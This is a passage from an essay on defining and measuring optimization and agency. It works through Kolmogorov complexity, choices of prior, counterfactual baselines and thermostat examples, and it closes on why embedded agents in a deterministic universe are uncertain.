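Since a simple reversible law can hardly change the complexity of the whole state, a large fall has to take place in a part and be paid for elsewhere, as with entropy. In Ebtekar and Hutter's account of Maxwell's demon, the demon copies the complicated state x of a system into its blank memory, and then uses the copy to clear the system:

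(0, x) → (x, x) → (x, 0).

The first entry is the memory and the second is the system. The system's complexity falls from K(x) to almost zero, but the complexity of the pair barely changes, because describing two copies of x takes about as many bits as describing one.

Zurek wanted to describe thermodynamics from the demon's point of view, where the outcome of each measurement is definite. He defines physical entropy as the information still missing plus the complexity of the data already collected. If each of 100,000 molecules is equally likely to be in either half of a box, 100,000 bits are missing before the demon looks. Afterwards none are missing, but the record typically has a complexity of about 100,000 bits. Physical entropy falls substantially only if the demon is very lucky and gets a result with a short description, such as all the molecules being on the left.

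A less familiar difficulty arises if the universe has discrete states and started in a simple one. We can then describe any part of it by giving the starting state, the law, the elapsed time and the part's location. If these take 3,000 bits altogether, every glass of water and every ice cube has a complexity of at most about 3,000 bits. The difference of 10²⁴ bits disappears, because the shortest program simulates the history of the universe and outputs the state of the glass or ice cube.

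Altair's comparison therefore needs a starting state with complicated details. A universe that began in a typical microstate of a special macrostate would have one, and so would a continuous universe with irregular digits below the resolution. Neither case requires anyone to be uncertain, but determinism doesn't guarantee either.

### The reference machine as a prior

K is defined relative to a fixed computer, which someone has to choose. On one computer, the programs 0, 10 and 110 might output the states A, C and D of the four-state system from the first section, while all other programs start with 111. The run from A to C to D then raises the complexity from 1 bit to 3. On a second computer, which gives D the shortest program and A the longest, the same run lowers the complexity from 3 bits to 1. By Altair's criterion, the system is optimized when complexity is measured with the second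 computer but not with the first.

Either computer can run the other's programs through an interpreter, so their values of K never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter. Ebtekar and Hutter consider a pessimistic case with interpreters of 12 gibibytes, or about 10¹¹ bits. In physical units this is less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin, which is negligible for an ice cube but enormous for a thermostat with three settings.

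The coding theorem makes the resemblance to a prior exact. Suppose we feed the computer a program made of fair coin flips. The probability that it outputs x and stops is

m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p that outputs x.

According to the theorem, K(x) = −log₂ m(x), up to a constant. (The values of m add up to less than 1 because some programs never stop.) If the state goes from x to y, complexity therefore falls by log₂(m(y)/m(x)), again up to a constant.

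This looks like Altair's relative optimization, log₂(p_x/p_y), with the fraction inverted. In Yudkowsky's measure and Altair's adaptation of it, a state is optimized if few states match or beat it under the prior, whereas in the complexity proposal, a state is optimized if m assigns it a higher probability.

The measurer introduces the weighting m by choosing a computer, although she has less freedom than with an ordinary prior. m doesn't describe ignorance, because nobody needs to flip the coins or be unsure of the state. The laws of physics might remove even the freedom to choose a computer. Janzing and colleagues suggest that future work could base K on computers whose elementary steps are realistic particle interactions. Ebtekar and Hutter imagine a machine with a microscopic control head, too small to have much arbitrary data built in, but they also leave the rigorous argument to future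 work. Even if these proposals succeed, the remaining constant could still determine the result for small systems.

### Why nobody can prove a fall

No program can calculate K for every state. The length of any program that outputs x is an upper limit on K(x), but a shorter program might also output x. Trying all the shorter programs may not rule this out, since some may still be running and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop.

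It is also impossible to prove a high lower limit on a state's complexity. Suppose a method could certify that a state's complexity is above a million bits. A short program could then search for the first state the method certifies and output it. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the certification. This is the idea behind Chaitin's incompleteness theorem.

To prove that a system's complexity fell substantially, we would have to prove that it was high beforehand, which the theorem rules out. Altair's criterion may have a definite answer in each case, but we can never prove a large fall for an individual state.

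In practice, people approximate K by compression. *Thermodynamic Entropy as Information* (2025) compresses microstates of condensed matter and adds the bits needed for the compression method to the bits needed for the particular microstate. A short compressed file shows that K is low, but a long one might mean that the method missed a pattern.

K can be bounded from below for most samples from a known distribution, because few of them can have programs much shorter than their codes under that distribution. But this estimate depends on a probability distribution, which K was meant to avoid. Similarly, *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) uses algorithmic randomness to identify individual starting states that lead to irreversible behaviour, but defines randomness relative to a chosen probability distribution P.

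Replacing K with a quantity that is easier to calculate could mean losing the second law. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that if a short program could find states where the new quantity is high, the same program could be used to erase those states reversibly. The quantity would then drop from a high value to almost zero in a closed system, which a second law would rule out.

### Libraries and frozen ponds

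Even if we could calculate K perfectly, it would often give the wrong answer about optimization. A library of 10,000 books with half a million characters each contains about 10¹⁰ bits of text, assuming roughly 2 bits per character after compression. Printing that text in 10,000 blank volumes raises the complexity of their pages by about 10¹⁰ bits, so by Altair's criterion the writers and printers have done the opposite of optimizing. A pond that holds 1,000 tonnes of water loses about 10³² bits of complexity when it freezes, even though nothing needs to steer it into that state.

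Tidying lowers complexity. Ebtekar and Hutter mention a sorted bookshelf as an example of a set of states with a simple description. There are 100! ways to arrange 100 different books, so a typical random order takes about 525 bits to specify, given a list of the books. Alphabetical order takes only a few bits. Reverse alphabetical order and order by height are about equally simple, so a low K doesn't show which order the owner wanted.

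The same problem arises with thermostats, because K ranks states only by simplicity, with the simplest first. Warming the air in a sealed room increases the number of microstates it could be in, and typically its complexity, while cooling it does the opposite. A thermostat that heats a cold room to 25 degrees would therefore count as working against optimization, while one that cools a hot room to 25 degrees would count as optimizing.

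### Scoring a regulator by compression

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, avoids some of these problems by measuring a chosen readout over time instead of the whole state. A world W and a regulator R are deterministic programs that exchange signals. R is a good regulator if it lowers the complexity of the readout compared with a run in which R's output is set to zero:

Δ = K(readout without R) − K(readout with R) > 0.

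A good home thermostat makes the temperature follow a regular pattern, which has a shorter description than the temperature of a house with the heater off or at a fixed setting. Because the readout is temperature, the molecules no longer dominate the result. But the comparison requires a baseline with a null action, which is one of the things Bostock wanted to avoid. The measure also can't distinguish the feedback thermostat from the playback device when both start at 15 degrees, because their readouts are identical.

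Ruffini also argues that a large Δ is strong evidence that R contains information about W. Ruffini assigns each combination of world and regulator a prior probability that halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. Given the observed readout, the probability of a particular combination is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ), where M is the number of bits that the descriptions of W and R share.

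To see the limits of this, suppose a radio produces a million bits of static unless something holds down its off switch, and R is a brick resting on the switch. The brick lowers the complexity of the readout by almost a million bits, yet it shares almost no information with the static. The bound still holds, because if we observe only the silence, a world that never contained any static explains it much better. But the run without the brick rules that world out. Every remaining explanation has to include the million bits of static, so Δ no longer counts against the brick.

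Ruffini calls the framework distribution-free, meaning it doesn't assume a random source for the readout. But the conclusion about R is still probabilistic and depends on the prior over programs.

### Wentworth's code for a goal

Description length can represent a goal if someone designs the code for that purpose. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) shows that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the expected length of a description in a suitable code. For finitely many states, the code uses the conversion of utilities into probabilities from the second section, now with an adjustable scale α > 0:

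q(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z,

where u(x) is the utility of x and Z is the sum of all the numerators. The best code for q uses −log₂ q(x) = log₂ Z − αu(x) bits for the state x. Since Z is the same for every state, the average description is shortest exactly when expected utility is highest.

Wentworth's example is building a house. We can give the possible states of the site utilities of 0, 2 and 5.

| State of the site | Utility | q if α = 1 | Bits | q if α = 2 | Bits |
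|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile of lumber | 0 | 0.027 | 5.21 | 0.001 | 10.02 |
| Half-built house | 2 | 0.108 | 3.21 | 0.015 | 6.02 |
| Finished house | 5 | 0.865 | 0.21 | 0.984 | 0.02 |

One builder finishes the house with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the lumber untouched. Her expected utility is 4, and with α = 1 the average description takes 1.21 bits. Another builder always stops halfway, so her utility is 2 and the description takes 3.21 bits. The first builder does better on both measures, and this is also true with α = 2.

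Wentworth splits the average length into the entropy of p, the distribution that the builder's actions produce, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q. For the first builder, these are 0.72 and 0.49 bits. If the entropy can't change, as in a closed mechanical system, maximizing utility means making p as similar to q as possible.

Although q has the form of a probability distribution, it represents what the owner of the site wants rather than what anyone believes. She can see a pile of lumber and be certain of it, while q gives the lumber a probability of 2.7%. Seeing the lumber gives her no reason to revise q, because she still wants a house. Changing α from 1 to 2 raises the probability of the finished house from 86.5% to 98.4% without affecting any choice between builders. If these numbers were credences, the change would alter which bets she should accept. Wentworth describes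 q as a "wrong" model that we use on purpose, to push the world towards states with short descriptions.

The other distribution, p, can express uncertainty but doesn't have to. If the owner knows exactly what will happen, p is a point mass and its entropy is zero. With α = 1, turning the lumber into a house still shortens the description from 5.21 bits to 0.21, so the measure gives a nonzero result even under full knowledge. The measure does require utilities, because an ordering alone would not determine the number of bits.

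The construction also has trouble with unlimited goals, as a reader of Wentworth's post noted when summarizing its assumption of a finite world. If utility is the number of houses and has no maximum, the numerators 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on have an infinite sum, and no positive α turns them into probabilities.

In a finite world, someone who wants a library can choose a code that gives full shelves a short description and blank volumes a long one. Kolmogorov complexity ranks them this way only if her preference is built into the reference machine.

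## Where the alternatives and their weights come from

To distinguish the feedback thermostat from the playback device, we have to compare the actual history with histories that never happened. We must choose which alternative histories to include and, for some measures, how much weight to give each one. Flint's basins and the response score need only the alternative histories, while entropy also needs weights.

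### What "had the room been warmer" can mean

Suppose the feedback thermostat's room starts at 15 degrees, so it is at 19.1 degrees at step 5. What would have happened if it had been at 20.1 degrees instead? Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, explains why such questions are puzzling under deterministic laws. His example is a reader who might have blinked one more time than she did. We naturally assume that, if she had, the distant past would have been the same and the laws would still have held. But the past and the laws together determine how often she blinked, so keeping both assumptions implies that if she had blinked once more, she would not have blinked once more.

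The room has the same problem, because if it starts at 15 degrees, the thermostat's rule can only bring it to 19.1 degrees at step 5.

Dorr proposes keeping the laws and changing the past. Each step multiplies any difference in temperature by 0.9, so the room would have had to start 1.69 degrees warmer to be one degree warmer at step 5. David Lewis, whose theory of counterfactuals Dorr criticizes, doubted that two lawful histories could stay only slightly different for long, because small differences tend to grow. Dorr replies that our best deterministic theories are continuous. If two histories start close enough together, they stay as close as we like for any finite time, so some lawful alternatives follow the actual history very closely until shortly before the change.

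This reply is meant for systems in which differences grow. In the thermostat's room they shrink, so a modest difference now requires a large one earlier. To be one degree warmer at step 50, the room would have had to start 194 degrees warmer. In a more detailed model, the extra degree might have a less drastic explanation, such as someone lighting a fire at step 49. But if the rule merges states, a state may have no lawful past. In the four-state system, for example, no state leads to A, so no history could have put the system in A.

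The main objection to changing the past is that it makes the past seem to depend on what we do now. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, illustrates this with a choice between two bets, adapted from Arif Ahmed. A woman is certain that the universe began in a particular state, c. The first bet pays $10 if it did and nothing otherwise. The second pays $1 if it did and $11 otherwise. She should clearly take the first, since she is certain that it will pay $10 and that the second would pay only $1.

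But suppose she takes the first bet and believes that choosing differently would have required a different beginning. Then she must also believe that the second bet would have paid $11. Causal decision theory recommends the option that would bring about the best result, so according to it she should have taken the second bet. Dorr doubts that our intuitions about such strange decisions are reliable.

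A different past causes a more practical problem when we compare devices, because it may change the device as well as the room. Suppose a technician always chooses a recording that suits the room's starting temperature. If the room had started at 16 degrees, she would have installed a recording of a run from 16 degrees, and the playback device would have added less heat. If we compare pasts this way, the playback device responds to the room just as well as the thermostat does. To avoid this result, we have to change the temperature but keep the same recording, a combination that the technician's habits rule out.

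### Small miracles

On Lewis's account, history would have been the same until just before the change, when a small miracle, meaning a brief local violation of the laws, would have caused it. The room would have had its actual temperatures up to step 4 and then gained one degree more than the rule allows.

Gallow objects with a similar pair of bets, on whether a law of nature ever fails. Someone who is certain that the laws never fail should bet that they don't. But if choosing differently would have required a law to fail, the bet on a failure would have won.

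Elga (2001) raises a different objection in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*. Lewis wanted to explain why the future depends on the present while the past does not, without assuming this direction, so he ranked alternative histories by how similar they are to the actual one. The most important criterion is avoiding large violations of the laws, and the next is matching the actual history exactly over as much of space and time as possible.

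In Elga's example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it is cooked. Lewis expected that a small miracle could prevent the crack only if the miracle happened before 8:00, perhaps by making a few extra neurons fire in Gretta's brain. A history that matched ours after 8:05 but lacked the crack would seem to need a huge miracle, because something would have to create the bits of egg on the pan and Gretta's memory of cracking the egg.

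Elga shows that a small miracle is enough to produce a history that matches ours after 8:05 but in which Gretta never cracked the egg. Suppose we take the exact state at 8:05, slightly move a few molecules in the pan, and run the laws backward. Without the change, the molecules' motions would push the egg back into its shell. This requires such precise coordination that the small change prevents it, and the egg stays in the pan. Lewis's criteria give no reason to prefer a history that matches ours before 8:00 over this one.

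This is a serious problem for a theory that derives the direction of dependence from similarity. It matters less for measuring optimization, because we can choose when the miracle happens.

### Interventions in a causal model

Judea Pearl's approach uses equations instead of complete histories. A causal model has an equation for each variable that depends on others. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with the value we want and leave the other equations unchanged. *Causal, Casual and Curious* calls this "mini-surgery" and compares it to Lewis's miracle.

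In Gallow's example, someone can bet a dollar that a coin will land heads. Let B be 1 if he bets and 0 if he doesn't, let H be 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let his winnings be W = B × H. If the coin lands heads and he didn't bet, setting B to 1 gives W = 1, so he would have won a dollar if he had bet. H stays at 1 because no equation makes the coin depend on the bet.

The equations need a causal direction, which algebra doesn't provide. We can write the thermostat's rule as T(next) = 0.9T + 2.5, or as T = (T(next) − 2.5)/0.9. If we set the temperature at step 5, the temperature at step 4 stays the same when we treat the first form as the causal equation, but changes when we treat the second that way. Glynn notes in *Of Miracles and Interventions* that an intervention, unlike a miracle, is a causal notion. An account based on interventions therefore can't explain causation in noncausal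 terms.

The main objection is that interventions depend on where we draw the boundary of the model. Pearl (2009) acknowledges in *Causality* that interventions disappear if the model includes the entire universe, because nothing remains outside to intervene. We can therefore intervene on a thermostat only after deciding where it ends and its surroundings begin.

Gallow uses causal models to defend both of our original assumptions. If someone had chosen differently, the laws would still have held and the beginning of the universe would have been the same, because her choice influences neither. But no complete history has the same beginning, obeys the same laws and includes the different choice. Gallow therefore has to reject the principle that if two things would have been true, whatever follows from them would have been true too.

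This approach also depends on which causal models are correct. Gallow points out that anyone can write down a model in which the result of an election depends on whether a particular person cut his toenails.

### What freezing a part requires

In the frozen world of the response score, the room starts at 16 degrees, but the thermostat repeats its actions from the actual run, which started at 15. The room is therefore always one degree warmer than in the actual run. The thermostat's rule would give 0.1 degrees less heat at each step, so the thermostat breaks its rule at all ten steps.

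No starting temperature leads to this history under the thermostat's rule, and a single small miracle isn't enough to produce it. A lawful past could produce the same temperatures if someone had replaced the thermostat with a device that played back the right recording, but that would be a different device.

Freezing therefore requires an intervention at every step. We delete the ten equations for the thermostat's actions, replace each with the action's actual value, and keep the equations for the room. We could also describe these replacements as ten small miracles. Flint's basins require much less, since each alternative is another starting state that follows the same rule.

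Holguín and Teitel (2024), in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, doubt there is a general answer to what we should keep fixed. They cite Quine's example of Caesar commanding in the Korean War. He would have used catapults if we keep his knowledge fixed, but atomic bombs if we keep the available weapons fixed.

Philosophers also discuss how an imagined change comes about. Suppose some people in New York say that they would be enjoying the tennis if they were at Wimbledon right now. If their past stayed the same until a second ago and they suddenly found themselves at Wimbledon, they would be too bewildered to enjoy anything. We usually imagine a gradual transition instead, called a ramp.

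A ramp can also affect measurements, for example when a thermostat reads the temperature one step late. If an extra degree appears suddenly at step 5, the thermostat doesn't react at first, and the whole degree remains at step 6. If half the degree appears at step 4 and the rest at step 5, only 0.95 degrees remain at step 6. Someone measuring optimization can deal with this by specifying exactly what changes and when, but the rule alone doesn't determine that choice.

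### Equal weights

The simplest way to weight a set of alternatives is to count every state equally. The result then depends on what we include in a state, as we saw with the dummy variables in the four-state system.

Altair's rule for someone who knows a little is to choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits what they know. Suppose a room can be cold, warm or hot, numbered 0, 1 and 2. If they know nothing else, each level has a probability of 1/3. If they know that the average level is 0.5, the probabilities are 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. If they know the exact level, only a point mass fits, so the rule doesn't help with the problem of full knowledge.

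For continuous states, both rules suggest a uniform distribution, but we have to decide what to spread evenly. Joseph Bertrand's paradox shows how much that choice matters. We draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and choose a chord at random. How likely is the chord to be at least as long as a side of the triangle?

We can choose the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle. If we put one corner of the triangle at the first endpoint, the second endpoint has to land on the opposite third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3. Or we can choose a direction and then a random distance from the centre. The chord is long enough if this distance is at most half the radius, so the probability is 1/2. Or we can choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The midpoint then has to land in a smaller circle with half the radius, which covers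 a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

If a machine draws a chord exactly as long as the triangle's side, and longer chords rank higher, Yudkowsky's formula gives three different results.

| What we spread evenly | Probability of a chord at least this long | Optimization power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints around the circle | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| Distance from the centre | 1/2 | 1 |
| Midpoint over the area | 1/4 | 2 |

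### Weights that the laws preserve

Perhaps we can use the laws themselves to choose what to spread evenly. By Liouville's theorem, the laws of a closed mechanical system preserve volume in phase space, so a distribution that is uniform by volume stays uniform.

However, the laws usually preserve other distributions too. Suppose a rule swaps A with B and C with D. It preserves equal weights of 0.25, but also weights of 0.4 each on A and B and 0.1 each on C and D. Similarly, a closed mechanical system preserves every distribution that depends only on its total energy.

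This approach fails for systems that converge. In the original four-state system, the only distribution the rule preserves is a point mass on D. For the feedback thermostat, it is a point mass on 25 degrees. These priors describe a system that has already reached its target, so there is nothing left for it to optimize.

Weighting by volume also gives an unhelpful result for complete mechanical states. As we saw in the two-bit universe, if every complete state has equal weight, no part ever becomes more likely to be in a good state. We therefore have to restrict the volume to starting states that have something in common, such as the low-entropy macrostate of the early universe.

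### Typicality

Typicality requires less than a full set of weights. Behaviour is typical if almost all the relevant states lead to it, so we only need to agree on which sets of states are negligible. For example, Elga considers all the microstates in which a cooked egg sits on a pan with a particular distribution of temperature and pressure. The microstates that lead to the egg uncooking itself and jumping back into its shell occupy a tiny part of the total volume.

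This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact weights. Suppose the exceptional states make up 10⁻²⁰ of the volume. Another prior that never gives a region more than 1,000 times its share of the volume would give these states a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁷, which is still negligible.

But what counts as negligible can also depend on the measure. The square-root program almost always succeeds if we measure its starting values by length, and almost always fails if we count representable numbers. We also can't use typicality to grade ordinary successes, such as the ball that reaches the bottom of the valley from 60% of its starting states.

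Judging by volume alone causes a further problem when we reason about the past. If we reverse every velocity in a microstate whose egg will jump back into its shell, we get a microstate whose egg came out of a shell. Reversing velocities preserves volume, so microstates whose egg came out of a shell are as rare as those whose egg will jump back into one. We would have to conclude that a cooked egg on a pan almost certainly didn't come out of a shell.

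To avoid this absurd conclusion, we must assume something about the past, such as that the universe began in a low-entropy state. Anyone who infers an optimizer from an unlikely outcome needs such an assumption too, because she is also reasoning from a present state to its past.

### A wheel that makes the prior almost irrelevant

In some systems, almost any smooth prior gives the same result. This idea is usually called the method of arbitrary functions. *Range Conception Arbitrary Functions and Related Modern Approaches to Probability* names Henri Poincaré, Eberhard Hopf and Johannes von Kries among the writers who based accounts of probability on it.

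Suppose a croupier spins a wheel with equal sectors, alternately black and red, starting at the beginning of a black sector. The distance the wheel turns determines the colour. *Review of Myrvold Beyond Chance and Credence* explains the method with two people, Alice and Bob, who have different priors about the spin.

Suppose Alice and Bob are both certain that the wheel will turn between 10 and 12 times. Alice thinks every distance in this range is equally likely. Bob thinks longer distances are more likely, and his probability density rises linearly from zero at 10 turns to its maximum at 12.

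| Number of sectors | Alice's probability of black | Bob's probability of black |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.438 |
| 36 | 0.500 | 0.493 |

In each pair of neighbouring sectors, Bob gives the red one slightly more weight because the wheel reaches it later. With narrower sectors, his density changes less from one to the next, so the difference almost disappears.

This works for other densities too. If there are m sectors, and V is the total amount by which the density rises and falls, the probability of black differs from 1/2 by at most V/(2m). Bob's density rises from 0 to 1 and drops back to 0, so V is 2. With 36 sectors, his probability of black is within 0.028 of 1/2.

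A prior that rises and falls with the sectors has a much larger V and can give any probability from 0 to 1, while a point mass always gives 0 or 1. The method therefore shows that different uncertain people will nearly agree, but it doesn't produce a probability for someone who knows exactly how far the wheel will turn.

Philosophers disagree about how to interpret the resulting probability of 1/2. Myrvold (2010), in *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances*, uses the method to define a kind of chance that is compatible with deterministic laws. Gallow's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* points out that the method needs initial probabilities, and takes them from the credences a reasonable person could start with. Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, argues that the arbitrary functions contribute little philosophically and that facts about actual frequencies can replace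 them.

Jacob Rosenthal defines the probability of a result as the share of starting states that lead to it, as long as this share is about the same in every region of starting states that isn't too small. This definition doesn't refer to beliefs, but we still need a way to measure shares and a standard for "too small".

The method can settle some questions about baselines. If two independent, vigorous spins of a pointer determine the endpoints of Bertrand's chord, the answer is very close to 1/3. Similarly, if vigorous tosses would otherwise have determined Altair's three coins, we have good reason to give heads a probability of 0.5 and count three heads as 3 bits.

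It doesn't help with the thermostat, though. With the thermostat in place, the temperatures converge, so every prior over starting temperatures from 5 to 45 degrees gives a probability of 1 that the room is between 24 and 26 degrees after 29 steps. But Yudkowsky's formula uses the probability of this outcome without the thermostat. If the room would have stayed at its starting temperature, that is the prior probability that it started between 24 and 26 degrees, so the number of bits depends entirely on which prior we chose.

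### From slopes to entropy

Entropy requires weights, which the response score does not use. We can find the exact relation between the two measures if the starting state is a single number x and the final state is f(x), where f is smooth and one-to-one.

The rule changes a tiny interval of width dx into one of width |f′(x)|dx. The new interval contains the same probability as the old one, so the density changes from p(x) to p(x)/|f′(x)|. The entropy of a continuous variable is the average of minus the logarithm of its density, and

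−ln[p(x)/|f′(x)|] = −ln p(x) + ln|f′(x)|.

Averaging both sides over the prior gives

final entropy − initial entropy = average of ln|f′(x)|.

After ten steps, the feedback thermostat has multiplied every difference by 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. The slope is 0.349 at every temperature, so its logarithm averages −1.05 under any prior. Every density therefore loses 1.05 nats of entropy. The response score is also 1.05, because a change keeps its full size when we freeze the thermostat.

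This also explains a result in *Briefly Extending Differential Optimization to Distributions*. After correcting the double counting, Bostock got 1.61 nats from a normal distribution, the same as from the response score. A uniform or lopsided distribution would have given the same value, because that system is also linear.

If f isn't linear, different starting states can have different slopes, and the prior determines how much each slope counts. But if f is smooth and we narrow the prior around the actual start x₀, the change in entropy approaches ln|f′(x₀)| whatever the shape of the density, provided that the slope at x₀ isn't zero. This limit is nonzero unless the slope is 1 or −1. In contrast, when Bostock narrowed a distribution over the thermostat with three settings, the score went to zero, and even its ratio to the remaining entropy depended on the distribution's shape.

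### Two priors for one thermostat

The thermostat with limited power shows how much the prior can matter. If it runs for ten units of time in a room that starts d degrees away from its target of 25, its response score in nats is

- 10 if d is at most 1,
- 11 − d if d is between 1 and 11,
- 0 if d is at least 11.

The average score is 8.4 nats for starting temperatures spread evenly from 20 to 30 degrees, and 1.2 nats for those spread evenly over the rest of the range from 5 to 45 degrees. A change in the starting temperature keeps its full size when we freeze this thermostat, so the average score equals the entropy removed.

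The first prior in the table spreads its weight evenly over the whole range. The second puts much more weight on 20 to 30 degrees than on the rest of the range, and spreads it evenly within each part. It might describe a mild climate, where most rooms start close to 25 degrees.

| Prior | Weight on 20 to 30 degrees | Weight on the rest | Entropy removed (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
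| Mild climate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 7.68 |

The thermostat removes more than twice as much entropy under the second prior, although its behavior at each temperature is the same under both. The response score for any given start is also the same, so the prior affects only the average.

We could make the average as low as 0 by considering only rooms that start more than 11 degrees from the target, or as high as 10 by considering only rooms that start within 1 degree of it. To give this thermostat a single number, we therefore have to choose which rooms to average over.

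### When states merge

The formula fails if f sends different starting states to the same final state, as it does for the thermostat with the rounding thermometer. A room at 15.45 degrees gives a reading of 15, so the thermostat adds 1 degree and the room reaches 16.45. A room at 15.55 degrees gives a reading of 16, so the thermostat adds 0.9 degrees and the room also reaches 16.45.

Within each rounding interval, the thermostat adds the same amount of heat to every room, so the slope is 1 almost everywhere and the formula gives no change in entropy. But with starts spread evenly from 5 to 45 degrees, about 20% of them share their final temperature with one other start. For each of these, we lose one bit, because we can't tell from the final temperature which of the two starts it came from. The entropy therefore falls by about 0.2 bits in the first step, even though the response score is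 zero.

In general, we have to subtract the average uncertainty about where a final state came from:

final entropy − initial entropy = average of ln|f′(x)| − average uncertainty about the start, given the final state.

The last term depends on the prior even when the slope is constant. Systems with discrete states have no slopes, so the last term is the only one, and no local value can replace the prior. In the four-state system with equal starting weights, each of the two possible states after one step could have come from two starts, which accounts for the 1 bit of entropy lost. For someone who knows the start, the term is zero.

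### When several variables matter

With several variables, the determinant of the matrix of slopes replaces f′. The entropy of the complete state changes by the average logarithm of the determinant's absolute value. For a closed mechanical system, the determinant is 1, so the change is zero under every prior. For any linear one-to-one rule, the change is the same under every prior, though it may not be zero.

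This doesn't carry over to the entropy of one variable. Suppose a draught also changes the temperature of the feedback thermostat's room, so that

T(next) = 0.9T + 2.5 + w,

where w is the effect of the draught and stays the same from one step to the next. The determinant for T and w together is 0.9, so their joint entropy falls by 0.105 nats per step whatever the prior. But most people care about the temperature of the room, not about the temperature and the draught together.

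Suppose the starting temperature and w have independent normal distributions, and w has a standard deviation of 1 degree. If the starting temperature has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the room's entropy after one step is 0.104 nats lower than it would be with a fixed heat output. If the starting temperature has a standard deviation of 1 degree, the difference is 0.050 nats, because more of the final variation comes from the draught, which the thermostat has not yet corrected. The response score is 0.105 nats in both cases.

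## What follows for the role of probability in agency

So far, the weights have come from whoever measures the system. An agent inside the universe may need weights of its own, because it has to act before it knows everything that affects the result. According to Altair, this uncertainty separates agency from optimization and is why an agent needs a utility function as well as an ordering.

### Two gambles and one ordering

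Altair's example has five states, ranked from A at the bottom to E at the top, and an agent that starts in C. A cautious option leads to B with probability 30% and to D with probability 70%. A risky option leads to A with probability 40% and to E with probability 60%. The table gives the expected utility of each option under three utility functions that all rank the states in the same order.

| Utilities of A, B, C, D and E | Cautious option | Risky option | Choice |
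|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Either |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 | 2.4 | 6 | Risky |
| −10, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.4 | −1.6 | Cautious |

The options tie if the utilities are evenly spaced. The agent should take the risk if E is much better than the other states, and avoid it if A is much worse.

Sometimes the ordering is enough to choose between the options. If the risky option led to D instead of E, the cautious option would be more likely to reach at least B, at least C and at least D, and neither option could reach E. The cautious option would then have higher expected utility under every utility function that respects the ordering.

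In a deterministic universe, the percentages must be the agent's credences, since they can't be chances. An agent that knew the result of every action could pick the action with the highest-ranked result. On Altair's account, agents therefore need utilities only because they are uncertain.

### Objections and the case of gradient descent

One commenter asked why an agent has to compare the two gambles at all, since it only needs to do something. It could toss a coin or use a rule that relies only on the ordering. If it chooses the option with the better worst case, it takes the cautious gamble, and if it chooses the option with the better median outcome, it takes the risky one. These rules produce decisions, but they ignore how bad the bad outcomes are. An agent using the median rule would choose a 51% chance of E and a 49% chance of A over getting D for certain, even if A is a catastrophe.

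The same commenter noted that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a utility function to anything whose choices meet certain conditions, but thought it hard to defend the view that meeting those conditions is what makes something an agent.

Another objection is that weights might also be useful for describing optimization. If a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, we could express this with something like a utility function. Altair replied that he had never needed such weights. He works with deterministic systems and single trajectories, where outcomes don't have frequencies. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a post from a 2024 AI Safety Camp project, disagrees, calling the definition based on orderings "quite limiting".

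Gradient descent, the method behind Flint's square-root program, is a borderline case. Altair doesn't consider it an agent, because it only follows the slope downhill. Someone pointed out that it seems to meet the definition of an agent in *Discovering Agents* by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022). Altair answered that he uses the word differently, and that calling gradient descent an agent seems far from ordinary usage.

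His description fits a single function well. If we replace the function with another smooth one that ranks all points the same way, the downhill direction normally stays the same. But people who train neural networks usually minimize an average error over many examples, and the rankings of points for the individual examples don't determine the downhill direction of that average.

Suppose two examples have errors of 1 and 5. Increasing a parameter lowers the first error at a rate of 3 and raises the second at a rate of 2. The total error falls, so gradient descent increases the parameter. If we square the errors, their total changes at a rate of 2 × 1 × (−3) + 2 × 5 × 2 = 14, so gradient descent decreases the parameter, even though squaring preserves the order of possible errors on each example. Gradient descent on an average therefore needs a numerical scale for errors, not just a ranking,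 as Altair's agents do. However, the weights in the average are shares of a set of examples, and the procedure doesn't have to represent uncertainty.

Another commenter made a point like Flint's, that having a utility function doesn't distinguish agents because every system maximizes something. One possible remedy is to exclude goals that, after some point, no later event can affect. This would rule out a goal that concerns only the final values of some parameters, because nothing that happens after those values are reached changes how well the goal is met.

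### Why agents in a deterministic universe are uncertain

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, a series of essays on agents that are part of the world they act in, helps explain where an agent's uncertainty comes from. Many formal theories treat an agent like a video game player, who sits outside the game and could in principle keep a complete model of it in mind. An embedded agent can't keep a complete model of its world, because it is smaller than the world that contains it.

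Suppose a universe consists of 1,000 bits, and an agent's memory makes up 100 of them. If every combination of bits is possible, each memory state is compatible with 2⁹⁰⁰ states of the universe. Better reasoning can't remove this uncertainty, because the memory doesn't have enough states to distinguish all the possibilities. In addition, the agent learns about the rest of the universe only through its sensors, which may miss most of it.

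Even complete information would not be enough, because an agent can't calculate everything that follows from what it knows. The rules of checkers are simple, and anyone can write down the opening position. Yet nobody knew until 2007 that the game ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. It requires anyone who is certain of the rules to be certain of all their logical consequences, so the only permissible credence in a draw was always 1. A credence of 90% in 2000 was sensible, but it violated the laws of probability. The credences of embedded agents therefore can't fully satisfy the theory we use to describe them.

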